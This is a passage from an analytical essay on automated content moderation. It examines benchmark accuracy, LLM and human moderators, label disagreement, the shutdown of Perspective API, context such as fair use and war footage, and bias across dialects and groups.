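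But the models also made mistakes that were hard to predict from the benchmarks. Offensive tweets that attacked no group were 2.5 to 19 times as common as hateful ones, depending on the language, and used many of the same swear words. They made up 32% of the 50 tweets that the best models ranked as most hateful. Political hatred was common on Twitter but rare in most academic datasets, and the models often missed it. Across the 12 samples, the models performed better where the targets of hate in the datasets more closely matched those in real tweets (a correlation of 0.76). Having more labelled examples made no clear difference.

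Adding human reviewers helps, but catching most of the hate takes many of them. Tonneau and colleagues calculated that if people reviewed the 1% of tweets with the highest scores, they would find only 20% to 40% of the hate in most of the samples. To catch more than 80%, they would have to review at least 10% of all tweets. For English alone, that is 5.1 million tweets a day, which would take nearly 1,800 reviewers at ten seconds per tweet.

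These results are strong evidence against trusting benchmark scores, but weaker evidence about what large platforms can do now. The researchers chose their models in August 2024, and both LLMs were small even then. Platforms also have private models and can use an account's history, which the researchers couldn't see. Some samples contained very few hateful tweets, with just 31 from Kenya, so the figures for individual countries are rough.

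### Language models against human moderators

Newer models do much better, but their measured accuracy still depends heavily on which posts they are tested on. Majumdar and colleagues showed this in their Bluesky experiment by testing the same models on random posts and on posts that Bluesky's own moderation service had already labelled.

| | Random posts | Posts Bluesky had labelled |
|---|---|---|
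| Share that broke the rules | 2.7% | 83.7% |
| Precision of Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| Precision of GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.87 |

On random posts, most of what GPT-5.6 flagged was acceptable, but the right-hand column by itself suggests that the two models were equally good and nearly ready to work alone.

The results in the right-hand column are even less impressive than they look. Of the 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled, about 163 broke no rule in the researchers' judgment. Gemini's precision and recall imply that it flagged roughly 110 of those, or two in three. Its precision stayed high only because violations were so common in the sample. The 163 posts were presumably borderline, since Bluesky had wrongly labelled them too. A company that tests a new system on its reviewers' queue could easily get a similar result.

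A single score can also hide the kind of mistake a model makes. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for LLM moderators, the small model Llama 3.1 8B tends to flag everything, while OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini has a competitive overall score but leaves nearly a fifth of the harmful content unflagged. A children's site would want a moderator that misses little harmful content, and a political forum would want one that rarely flags acceptable posts, so neither could choose sensibly from a ranking by overall score.

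Direct comparisons with professional reviewers are scarcer. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025) tested several models that process both images and text on brand safety, which means deciding whether an advertiser would want to appear beside a piece of content. The reviewers were more accurate overall, especially where a decision depended on context, but Google's Gemini models matched or beat their recall in two categories. A senior member of the reviewers' own team judged their work, which may have inflated their scores. The models tested are also well behind today's, so the result doesn't show whether people would still be more accurate.

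Meta has tested newer systems and says they beat its human reviewers. In March 2026 it announced that one system had caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams did, while cutting the rate of mistakes by more than 60%. In November, Harrison Dupré reports, Meta said that the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations on average.

Suppose reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 of them correctly. With 10% more violations caught and 13% fewer wrongful removals, the software would correctly remove 990 posts and wrongly remove 87, raising precision from 90% to about 92%. This gain is worthwhile, particularly if the software is also faster and spares people from looking at the posts, but it is much smaller than the March announcement may have led readers to expect. The company probably announced its software's best category first.

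That calculation had to assume the reviewers' error rate, because Meta gives only the relative improvement. If reviewers wrongly removed 5% of the posts they took down in the March test, a 60% cut would leave 2%. If they were wrong 40% of the time, it would leave 16%. "Mistakes" could also include violations that the reviewers missed, which would change the calculation.

Four other details are missing:

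- **The correct answers.** Meta compares its software's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers". If they set the answers, the test measures agreement with them, and the people whom the software beat were presumably more junior colleagues.
- **The categories.** An average may combine easy spam with difficult hate speech.
- **The languages.** An average over mostly English posts would reveal little about the many other languages that Meta's new systems cover.
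- **The sample.** Random posts, user reports and posts that reviewers had already removed would each give different results, as they did on Bluesky.

It is also unclear which model the figures describe. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report, already gives the same 13% and 10%. It adds that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and had recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. In November, Meta attributed the same figures to its "latest tests".

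None of this shows Meta's claims are false. The Bluesky results make it quite believable that a current LLM finds violations an existing system misses. But Meta is using these claims to justify replacing much of its human review, and it could answer most of these questions with a single table.

### Who decides what is correct

Even a complete table would depend on someone's judgment of which posts broke the rules. Researchers usually ask several people to label each post and treat the majority's answer as the truth. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) worked out how much this practice inflates the results.

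On a popular toxicity task from Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that makes Perspective API, the best models scored 0.95 on ROC AUC. ROC AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5. This measure doesn't depend on how rare toxic comments are, so the base-rate problem can't explain any gap.

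Suppose three of five people call a comment toxic and two disagree. A classifier that labels it toxic is scored as fully correct, although 40% of the people think the label is wrong. No label could match more than three of their judgments.

Some disagreement comes only from carelessness, however, and should not count against a classifier. Gordon and colleagues therefore estimated how often people contradict themselves when they see the same item again. They used this rate to separate slips from each person's "primary label", the answer that person would give most often if asked repeatedly. They then compared every prediction with each person's primary label instead of the majority's answer.

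After the correction for disagreement, a hypothetical classifier that always predicts the majority's answer scored only 0.73 on the toxicity task. The same correction changed scores very little on ordinary tasks such as recognising objects in photos. The limit therefore comes from people's disagreement about toxicity, and better software could not remove it while still giving everyone the same answer.

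Even expert moderators disagree. Gordon and colleagues cite a study of one large Reddit forum in which expert moderators disagreed on 29% of removed posts. In another study, of about 24,000 tweets, a majority of labellers called 5% hate speech, but only 1.3% were called hate speech by every labeller. At least one labeller therefore disagreed on about three quarters of the tweets that counted as hate speech.

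High agreement figures can be misleading for the same reason that accuracy can. Most tweets are harmless, so labellers can agree on nearly all tweets and still disagree about much of the hate. In HateDay, all three labellers agreed on 93.4% of tweets, but the remaining 6.6% is about nine times the share of tweets that were hateful.

A good objection to this is that a platform has to decide whether a post broke a written rule, and a rule can be applied correctly even if many people dislike the result. Tonneau and colleagues took this view when they gave their labellers detailed guidelines and trained them until their labels agreed well enough.

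The objection holds when the rule is clear and people have misread it. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset on toxic comments in context, offers some help in judging how often that happens, because the researchers sorted their annotators' disagreements by cause. Some were plain errors. In others, both answers were correct, or the disagreement followed from an earlier question on which the annotators had differed. The researchers put the rest in a separate category because none of these causes explained them. Better instructions might remove the errors, but they are unlikely to settle every dispute about whether a remark is degrading.

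Meta's 91% measures how faithfully its systems follow Meta's reading of its rules, while Gordon and colleagues' 0.73 measures how far a perfect classifier's decisions could match what individual people think. A company can do well on the first measure and still make many decisions that its users consider wrong.

The choice of labellers can also change the decisions. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) modelled each labeller individually, so that a forum could choose what sort of people sat on a simulated jury for each comment. When practitioners picked diverse juries, 14% of classifications changed.

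### The end of Perspective API

Perspective API shows what can happen when a whole field adopts one company's measure of toxicity. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 as a free service that scores comments for toxicity from 0 to 1. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, including comments for the New York Times. It closes on 31 December 2026. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied the service, and argues that it was never fit for its central role.

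The first problem is Jigsaw's definition of a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to make people leave a discussion. It isn't obvious that rude comments make people leave. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds made them spend less time there. The same insult may make some readers leave and others join the argument.

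The labels don't match the definition either. Jigsaw's instructions let labellers mark a comment as toxic if it was rude *or* likely to make people leave. They could therefore mark a rude joke as toxic even if everyone in the thread enjoyed it, though it would not be toxic by the published definition. The software learned from the labels, so it measured something broader than the definition Jigsaw gave its users.

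Its scores are also easy to misread. Jigsaw adjusted them to a dataset in which half the comments were toxic. If 90% of the comments that score 0.9 in such a dataset are toxic, only about 8% of those that score 0.9 would be toxic on a forum where 1% of all comments are toxic but which otherwise resembles the dataset. A moderator on that forum who took 0.9 to mean "90% likely to be toxic" would be badly wrong, for the same reason that precision was only 47% in the opening example.

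Jigsaw also retrained the model without giving each version a citable number. Updates were sensible, because slurs and coded language change, but users couldn't tell which version had produced a score. Hartmann and colleagues describe how other researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings for testing whether language models produce toxic text. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49% even though the text was unchanged. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on another benchmark. Anyone who compared old scores with new ones could have mistaken Jigsaw's update for progress in making models safer.

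Researchers often used Perspective both to label the training data for a new classifier and to evaluate that classifier. A classifier that copied Perspective's mistakes would score higher than one that corrected them. Platforms could have a similar problem if they use related LLMs both to enforce their rules and to measure what enforcement has missed. The models may miss the same violations, which would make measured prevalence lower than actual prevalence.

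Outsiders know so much about these faults because Jigsaw was unusually open. It published documentation, training data and its own tests for bias, while most commercial competitors published far less. Although Perspective scored poorly, it did better than academic models in most of the HateDay languages. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that the volume of criticism of Perspective doesn't mean it is worse than tools nobody can inspect.

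Before the shutdown, Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers would at least have a fixed record for comparison. They found no existing replacement with both a clear definition of what it measures and fixed versions. OpenAI's free moderation service, for example, offers its latest model under a name that stays the same when the model changes. Among other things, they want a successor whose score reflects the share of people who consider a comment toxic. A comment that divides readers evenly would then score about 0.5, and a moderator could see that it was contested before deciding what to do.

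## Context: what a post does not show by itself

People may disagree about a comment because their values differ or because they are imagining different situations. Context is whatever a moderation decision may depend on apart from the words or picture that triggered it. It includes who is speaking, to whom, where and when, what people said earlier, and what the speaker is trying to do.

Suppose a platform bans slurs used as attacks but lets people quote them, reclaim them or repeat them when reporting abuse. Someone comments, "You're such a [slur]."

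| Situation | What the comment is | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger writes it under a woman's photo | An attack | Remove |
| Her friend writes it, and both belong to the group | A reclaimed use | Leave up |
| A film fan is answering "What does he say just before the fight?" | A quotation | Leave up |
| A woman is answering "What did your boss call you?" | A report of abuse | Leave up |

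The wording is the same in all four cases, so neither a person nor a program could judge them all correctly from the comment alone.

Where people live affects how they read the rules as well as the posts. In Iyer's transcript, Willner recalls Facebook's first attempt to outsource nudity moderation to India. The rules required reviewers to take down anything sexually explicit, and the reviewers immediately started removing photos of people kissing and holding hands.

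### Can software judge fair use?

Some critics think software cannot make certain judgments of this kind at all. A well-known version of the argument comes from copyright. US law lets people copy protected work without permission if the use is fair, as it often is in criticism, parody and news reporting. In *Fair Use Infrastructure for Rights Management Systems*, the legal scholars Burk and Cohen (2001) asked whether engineers could design copy-protection software that allows fair uses of digital music and films.

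Burk and Cohen call fair use "irreducibly a situation-specific determination". A fixed limit, say 30 seconds of a song, would not capture it, because fairness doesn't depend only on quantity. A scholar may sometimes copy a whole work fairly, while a much shorter extract can be unfair if other considerations weigh against it. To automate the decision, programmers would have to foresee every kind of use and how a court would rule on it, and courts adapt the doctrine as conditions change.

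They were also wary of building in a minimum that copyright owners and users had negotiated. In 1976, educators, librarians and the copyright industries agreed on such a minimum for classroom photocopying, and even courts came to treat it as the most that anyone could fairly copy.

Burk and Cohen write that there is no feasible way for software to do the job "at least for now", though their word "irreducibly" suggests that it never could. Their reasons apply mainly to programs whose developers must spell out each case in advance. A language model can apply a broad standard to a case that its developers never imagined, though it may do so badly, and only testing can show whether it does.

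A weaker claim still holds, that the software lacks information. Whether a clip is fair use depends partly on why someone used it and how it affects the market for the original, and the video file may show neither. Giving a careful person exactly what the software had can distinguish the two claims. If the person also fails, the system needs more information, but if the person succeeds, the software needs to interpret the material better, which it may still learn to do.

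Gorwa and colleagues think later evidence supports Burk and Cohen. They cite studies by Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren, by Erickson and Kretschmer, and by Urban and colleagues, which report that automated copyright enforcement blocks a substantial amount of legitimate material on video-sharing sites. They also cite Soha and McDowell, who found that even a YouTube user with a clear case of fair use can need months and legal help to win. These findings are good evidence of harm, but they do little to support the strong claim, because YouTube's Content ID compares recordings without checking why anyone used them.

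### Videos of the Syrian war

In August 2017 YouTube said it was using machine learning to find and remove extremist videos. Gorwa and colleagues note that automated systems then removed thousands of videos that activists and civil society groups had uploaded to document atrocities in Syria. A recruiter and a human rights group may post the same footage of a killing for different purposes. Platforms take this into account in their rules. Facebook, for example, has traditionally allowed terrorist imagery in reputable news reports and in posts that condemn the group responsible.

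YouTube deleted the account of Raqqa Is Being Slaughtered Silently, an activist group that documented abuses by ISIS. According to TRT World, YouTube later restored it with help from the Syrian Archive, which preserves footage of the war. The archive has helped restore more than 650,000 videos that YouTube had removed since 2017, only a fraction of the total. In CNN's *YouTube and Syria* (2017), YouTube said that "sometimes we make the wrong call" and that it quickly reinstates videos when it learns of a mistake.

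These mistaken removals happened before the pandemic. Human Rights Watch's *Video Unavailable* (September 2020) notes that, according to YouTube, people at that time still checked every video flagged as extremist before removing it. If so, human reviewers approved the removals, and the classifier was not solely to blame. The reviewers may have been in a hurry, or the videos may not have shown who posted them and why.

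Human Rights Watch also checked 5,396 social media items that its reports had cited since 2007 and found that 619, or 11%, were gone. That figure doesn't show how many were removed by software or how many broke a rule. Other losses are even harder to count. Of the rule-breaking videos that YouTube's software flagged in the first quarter of 2020, YouTube took down about half before any user had seen them.

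A moderator can't be expected to know on the day a video is uploaded whether a prosecutor will eventually need it, because investigators may not open a case until years after a crime. EFF's *Documentation of War Crimes Disappeared by Automated Tools* (2019) describes how the International Criminal Court used videos of war crimes in Libya, which the Syrian Archive had found on social media, to support an arrest warrant.

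Human Rights Watch accepts that platforms should promptly remove material that could incite violence, but it wants an independent organisation to keep copies for investigators. US platforms must similarly preserve child abuse material for 90 days and send a copy to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. For evidence of war crimes, this seems a better remedy than waiting for a more accurate classifier, since it preserves the video even when the software misclassifies it. It is less help to activists who want the public to see their footage now.

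### Using a word and mentioning it

Software can also fail when all the context it needs is in the text. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote 3,728 short English sentences, grouped into 29 tests, to expose such failures. They based the tests on earlier research and on interviews with 21 employees of 16 non-governmental organisations, several of whom complained that moderation systems punished people for quoting abuse to condemn it. Eleven of the tests contain harmless sentences that closely resemble hateful ones, as "I love immigrants" resembles "I hate immigrants".

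The sentences are easy for a human reader to classify. Five trained annotators checked each one, and the researchers dropped any that fewer than four labelled as intended. They also left out anything that required knowledge of a conversation, as well as humour, because people disagree about when it is hateful.

The researchers tested two commercial systems, Perspective API and SiftNinja, and two classifiers built on BERT, an early Google language model. The BERT classifiers were trained on different collections of tweets. The table shows the percentage of sentences each system classified correctly.

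| | BERT, first set of tweets | BERT, second set of tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful sentences | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| Reclaimed slurs | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Quoting hate to denounce it | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |

SiftNinja got its two high scores by labeling nearly everything harmless. The other systems seem to have reacted mostly to alarming words and phrases. The training data mattered a great deal. The two BERT classifiers shared a design, but on 19 sentences containing the same reclaimed racial slur, the first got 17 right and the second got none.

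*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages but left out reclaimed slurs, because most of those languages have no direct equivalents. Developers therefore can't rely on translating what they know about such words from English.

Quoting hate to denounce it involves the philosophical distinction between using a word and mentioning it. Someone uses the word "bananas" when saying that bananas have a peel, and mentions it when saying that "bananas" has seven letters. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested language models on this distinction in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*. They used pairs of texts, each made up of a hateful or false claim and a reply that often repeated some of its words.

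GPT-4, the best model Gligorić and colleagues tested, mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate and 23% of the replies to misinformation. When the task was only to detect hate speech or misinformation, it wrongly flagged 8.9% of the replies to hate and 10.2% of the replies to misinformation. Across both tasks, it wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies in which it had confused mention with use, but only 4.5% of the others. It also wrongly flagged 25% of the replies to misinformation that contained quotation marks and about 10% of those that didn't, even though quotation marks should have made mentions easier to recognize. The researchers suspect that people quote the harshest language word for word.

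The researchers then explained the distinction in the prompt, added examples and told GPT-4 to reason step by step. With these changes, it wrongly flagged 1.6% of replies to hate, down from 8.9%. It also caught less of the real hate, 77.6% instead of 80.0%.

Whether a platform should accept that trade depends on how many hateful posts it gets relative to replies. With 1,000 of each, the new prompt would spare 73 replies and miss 24 more hateful posts. With 10,000 hateful posts and 1,000 replies, it would still spare 73 replies but miss about 240 more hateful posts. Gligorić and colleagues also warn that people can disguise abuse as counterspeech.

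Still, these results count against the strong claim, because a few paragraphs of instructions removed over 80% of one kind of error in a model that is now far out of date.

Newer models have not all improved in the same way. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, Fasching and Lelkes ran 1.3 million generated sentences through several moderation systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a moderation model from Mistral treated slurs as harmful even in sentences such as "All [slur] are great people", while other systems gave more weight to the positive sentiment. It isn't obvious which approach is right, because someone who uses a slur to praise a group may still be insulting it, and the sentence alone doesn't show who is speaking.

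### Memes and local knowledge

A meme can be harder to moderate than a sentence because its meaning may depend on a picture, a caption and a reference that only locals would recognise. In 2025 Zeng, Guan and Matamoros-Fernández studied hateful images that circulated among Chinese speakers on Instagram and targeted people from mainland China. They tested how well Gemini-1.5 and GPT-4o-mini, which process both images and text, could identify the hate without labelled examples, and compared the results with experts' labels. The models labelled too much content as hateful, sometimes described things that weren't there, and lacked the linguistic and cultural knowledge to interpret some of the images.

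The experts could see what the models missed, so the models seem to lack knowledge that better training might supply. In *Detecting Offensive Memes with Social Biases in Singapore Context*, Cao, Shan and colleagues (2025) tried this by training a fairly small model on 112,000 memes and combining it with software that reads and translates the captions. The system classified 80.6% of test memes correctly. Given one offensive and one inoffensive meme, it would rank the offensive one higher about 82% of the time.

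That is good enough to help reviewers but well short of what a platform would need to remove memes automatically. The training labels also came from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that may have misunderstood some Singaporean jokes, so local examples can't fully replace local labellers.

Both studies used models that are now well out of date, so today's models probably do better. The studies can't show how much better, and a high score on English sentences would be weak evidence of how well a model handles Chinese or Singaporean memes.

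### Reading the thread and the profile

Defenders of language models can fairly answer much of this by saying that contractors often lack context too. Willner points out that a reviewer may make a thousand decisions a day. In an eight-hour shift, that leaves less than 29 seconds for each, too little time to consult a hundred-page policy. A model could read the policy, the whole thread and both users' profiles every time.

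A machine learning model may also recognise things that few reviewers would. Willner's example is Napalm Girl, a photograph of a child after an attack in Vietnam. Nearly everyone agrees that Facebook should allow photographs that have won a Pulitzer Prize, but reviewers can follow such a rule only if they know which photographs have won.

Models can use information about the speaker well when they have it. In *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations*, Davidson (2025) gave models a hate speech policy and simulated posts that varied in the slur, the user's demographics and other details, then compared their decisions with those of 1,854 people. The larger models came close to human judgment, though biases remained, especially in smaller models. Prompts could make the models more sensitive to context but couldn't make them ignore it, which is a drawback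 for a platform that wants to apply the same rule to every speaker.

An earlier version of the study, *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, found that GPT-4o recognised the norms that let marginalised groups reclaim slurs. The model's judgments were more nuanced when both pictures and text indicated who was speaking.

The gap has therefore narrowed considerably where the relevant facts are visible. A language model given the full thread may well do better than a contractor who sees only one comment.

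Collecting this context can intrude on users' privacy. To recognise an affectionate slur between friends, software may have to establish that both friends belong to the group the slur targets. For some slurs, that means inferring a person's religion or sexuality from their photos, contacts and old posts. Users who keep such things private may have to reveal them or lose their comments. Trolls can also falsely claim to belong to the group in their profiles so that the software allows their slurs.

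Burk and Cohen had a similar worry about making people apply for permission to use copyrighted work. A parodist can normally stay anonymous, and having to identify herself might discourage her from making the parody.

Platforms already look beyond individual posts. Twitter told Human Rights Watch in 2020 that it increasingly considered how accounts behaved before looking at what they posted. Looking at behavior first can help the company avoid misreading users' words, but it requires the company to keep monitoring what they do.

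Some context isn't recorded anywhere, so a model can't use it. The two women may have met at school and never mentioned it online. A Syrian who uploads footage of a bombing may leave out his name and his reasons because including them would be dangerous. A platform can sometimes ask for the missing context. Before removing the affectionate comment, it could ask the woman who received it whether she objects, without knowing what group she belongs to. But she might take a day to answer, and if the comment was an attack, it would stay up in the meantime unless the platform hid it.

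## Fairness between groups, dialects and languages

When a woman affectionately greets her friend with a slur, a platform can fail her by removing the comment. It can also fail her by leaving up a stranger's comment that attacks her with the same word. A filter that removed every use of the slur would take down both comments, and one that ignored the word would leave both up. People who call moderation biased against a group may mean either harm, and reducing one can make the other worse.

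Some fairness studies compare posts written by different groups, such as Black and white users, while others compare posts about different groups, whoever wrote them. Wrongful removals mainly hurt the people who write the posts, and missed abuse hurts the people it targets. Many tests use posts about groups because researchers seldom know who wrote a post.

### Three measures that can't all be equal

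Group fairness requires some measure of a system's decisions or errors to be equal across groups. Three measures matter most in moderation:

- With equal false positive rates, the system wrongly removes the same share of each group's allowed posts.
- With equal false negative rates, it misses the same share of the violations in each group.
- With equal precision, the same share of the removed posts in each group really broke the rules.

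People who follow the rules have the most reason to want equal false positive rates, while targets of abuse have the most reason to want equal false negative rates among posts about them. Equal precision matters when a platform judges users by their past removals, for instance by closing an account after several of them. If precision is lower for one group, its members have more mistaken removals on their records for every correct one.

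When one group's posts break the rules more often than another's, simple arithmetic nearly always prevents all three measures from being equal. Let $p$ be the share of a group's posts that break the rules, FNR the false negative rate and PPV the precision. The system correctly removes a share $p(1-\text{FNR})$ of the group's posts. Each correct removal comes with $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrongful ones, which at 80% precision means one wrongful removal for every four correct ones. Dividing the wrongful removals by the share of allowed posts, $1-p$, gives the false positive rate:

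$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different values of $p$, their false positive rates must differ. In the invented example below, 1% of group A's posts and 4% of group B's break the rules.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Violations | 1,000 | 4,000 |
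| Violations removed | 700 | 2,800 |
| Allowed posts removed | 175 | 700 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 30% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 0.18% | 0.73% |

The system removes allowed posts in group B at about four times the rate in group A. If the platform requires a rate of 0.18% for both groups and also keeps their false negative rates equal, precision in group B has to be about 94%, so 6% of group B's removals are mistakes, compared with 20% of group A's. If it instead keeps precision at 80% in both groups, it can catch only about 17% of the violations in group B. The platform therefore has to let at least one of these measures differ between the groups, and someone can fairly object whichever one it chooses.

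The conflict disappears only if both groups break the rules equally often or the system never removes an allowed post. A more accurate system makes the conflict less important. At 98% precision, with the same false negative rate, the system would wrongly remove about 14 posts in group A and 57 in group B. The ratio is still four to one, but the errors affect far fewer people.

### Words that name a group

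An early toxicity classifier from Jigsaw, the maker of Perspective API, gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the fault to the classifier's training data, 127,820 labelled comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in 0.5% of all comments. If about 9.6% of the comments were toxic, as in the test data, then nearly 60% of those containing "gay" were toxic, so treating the word as a sign of toxicity would have been right more often than not on that data.

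To measure the problem, Dixon and colleagues put 51 identity terms into sentence templates such as "I am [term]" and "I hate all [term]". This gave them 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. The sentences for each term were otherwise identical, so any difference in error rates had to come from the term. They added up the gaps between each term's false positive rate and the overall rate, and did the same for false negatives.

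Their remedy was to add 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected terms. The total gap fell by 29% for false positives and by 16% for false negatives. Adding the same number of random passages didn't help, so the improvement came from the choice of passages. The classifier ranked ordinary comments almost as well as before. The repair took little effort, but it covered only the terms on the list, and sizeable differences remained.

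The researchers also showed how a common test can hide bias. In their invented example, a model separates toxic from harmless comments equally well whether they contain "tall", "average" or "short", with a ROC AUC of 0.93 for each word. But it gives every comment with "short" a higher score. When all the comments are ranked together, ROC AUC falls to 0.79, because harmless comments with "short" outrank toxic ones with the other words. A platform that tested each group separately would miss this, and a single threshold would remove far more harmless comments with "short" than with the other words.

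Whether a biased score harms anyone depends on how the platform uses it. If a site deletes high-scoring comments, people who mention being gay lose theirs. If it holds every comment for review and starts with the highest scores, the same bias gets their comments published first.

### When the labels are biased

Software can also be biased against speech that doesn't name any group. African American English (AAE) is a dialect common among Black Americans, though not all of them use it and some other people do. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and its AAE equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", a score of 95%.

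Sap and colleagues trained classifiers on two widely used sets of labelled tweets, one of about 25,000 and the other of about 100,000. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its words and compared the classifiers' errors across dialects.

| Error | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| First set: tweets not labelled offensive that the classifier called offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Second set: tweets not labelled abusive that the classifier called abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
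| First set: offensive or hateful tweets that the classifier called neither | 1.1% | 7.9% |

Writers of white-aligned English had fewer harmless tweets wrongly flagged, and more of their offensive tweets were missed. The first set of tweets came from a search for about 1,000 hate speech terms, so the 46% error rate can't be assumed to hold for ordinary tweets. But when the researchers ran the classifiers on 56 million other tweets, AAE tweets were still more than twice as likely to be labelled "offensive" or "abusive". In a separate collection from people who had reported their race, tweets by African Americans were 1.5 times as likely to be labelled "offensive".

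These last two comparisons measure how often the classifiers flagged tweets, not how often they were wrong. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and acknowledged that checking this would take a deep understanding of each community's norms.

They did find good evidence that labellers misread the dialect. They asked online workers to judge 1,351 tweets, with five workers per tweet in each version of the task. Without any information about dialect, the workers said that 42.5% of the AAE tweets could offend someone. The figure was 33.1% when the instructions mentioned the dialect and 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, so the lower figures aren't necessarily correct. Still, labels that depend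 so much on the instructions are an unreliable standard for judging software.

Biased labels can also make the figures in the earlier example misleading. Suppose both groups really break the rules in 1% of their posts, but labellers mistake 3,000 harmless posts in group B's dialect for violations. Group B's measured rate is then 4%, and its column in the table looks the same as before. If the system removes mislabelled posts as often as real violations, 2,100 of the 2,800 removals counted as correct are mistakes. The company measures a precision of 80%, but the true precision is 20%. A company that defends unequal error rates by pointing to unequal rates of rule-breaking therefore needs to show that its labellers understood the posts.

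Friendly insults pose a similar problem. *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) draws on linguistic research into "mock impoliteness", which LGBTQ people use with one another to cope with hostility. Software that scores only the words may penalize LGBTQ people when it should protect them. Hartmann and colleagues' review of Perspective cites this study as evidence that the service disproportionately flagged LGBTQ content.

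Surveys can reveal harms that test sets leave out. Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues surveyed social media users in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences* and reported that conservative, transgender and Black users had content removed disproportionately often. The reasons may differ between the groups. If members of one group break a rule more often, even a faultless system will remove more of their posts, so researchers need to check the posts as well as the removal rates to judge whether the system is fair.

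### Five commercial services

Many smaller sites rent their moderation software, and until recently outsiders had tested little of it. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw between March and August 2024. Their test data contained equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts for each group, so differences in how often groups broke the rules couldn't explain differences in the errors.

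The table compares two of their four datasets. ToxiGen contains mostly implicit hate, which avoids slurs and threats, while HateXplain consists of short, explicit posts.

| | ToxiGen: false positive rate | ToxiGen: false negative rate | HateXplain: false positive rate | HateXplain: false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5.6% | 33.2% | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| Amazon | 7.2% | 51.9% | 44.2% | 20.0% |
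| Perspective | 1.2% | 75.4% | 42.3% | 20.6% |
| Microsoft | 16.4% | 63.9% | 61.2% | 10.3% |
| Google | 39.1% | 35.5% | 76.8% | 4.0% |

Every service missed at least a third of the implicit hate and wrongly flagged at least 41% of the harmless posts in the explicit set. Both errors seem to have much the same cause. The researchers estimated how much each word had contributed to the wrong decisions and found that the services relied heavily on words that name groups. The services flagged harmless posts that contained these words and missed hateful posts that didn't, especially if the hateful posts contained pleasant words such as "lucky" or "health".

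Some groups fared much worse than others. In one set of 400 texts about Jewish people, Google's service flagged 385, including at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Hate against disabled people often went undetected.

Another experiment changed only the group named in a sentence. Most minority terms raised the hate score compared with the majority term, though terms for Latino people often lowered it. The increase was largest for LGBTQ terms, particularly "gay". OpenAI's service showed the least bias, so a site's choice of supplier can change how it treats a minority even if its written rules stay the same.

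Part of ToxiGen is machine-written, and sites can choose their own thresholds, so these percentages don't predict what a particular site would remove. Perspective had a very low false positive rate on ToxiGen but many misses, which suggests that a lower threshold would have suited those texts better. The audit also predates the current generation of language models.

### Have language models fixed it?

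Large language models may have inherited some of these classifiers' bias through their training data, even though they learn from far more text. Hartmann and colleagues note in their review of Perspective that developers, including Google and DeepMind, used the service to remove toxic text before training language models. A filter that wrongly flags AAE and reclaimed slurs leaves a model trained on the remaining text with fewer examples of both.

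*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) offers some evidence that models still favour the standard dialect. All six models tested preferred standard English continuations even when the preceding text was in AAE. One rated "I'm going to stay in my room" a likelier continuation of a real AAE tweet than "Imma stay in my room". Such a model may still moderate AAE fairly, since assigning a sentence a lower probability isn't the same as classifying it as offensive.

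In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested moderation more directly by giving 300 posts to four general models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and to four systems built for moderation. There were 100 posts for each of three slurs, one racist, one homophobic and one misogynist. At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether each post reclaimed the slur or used it as an attack.

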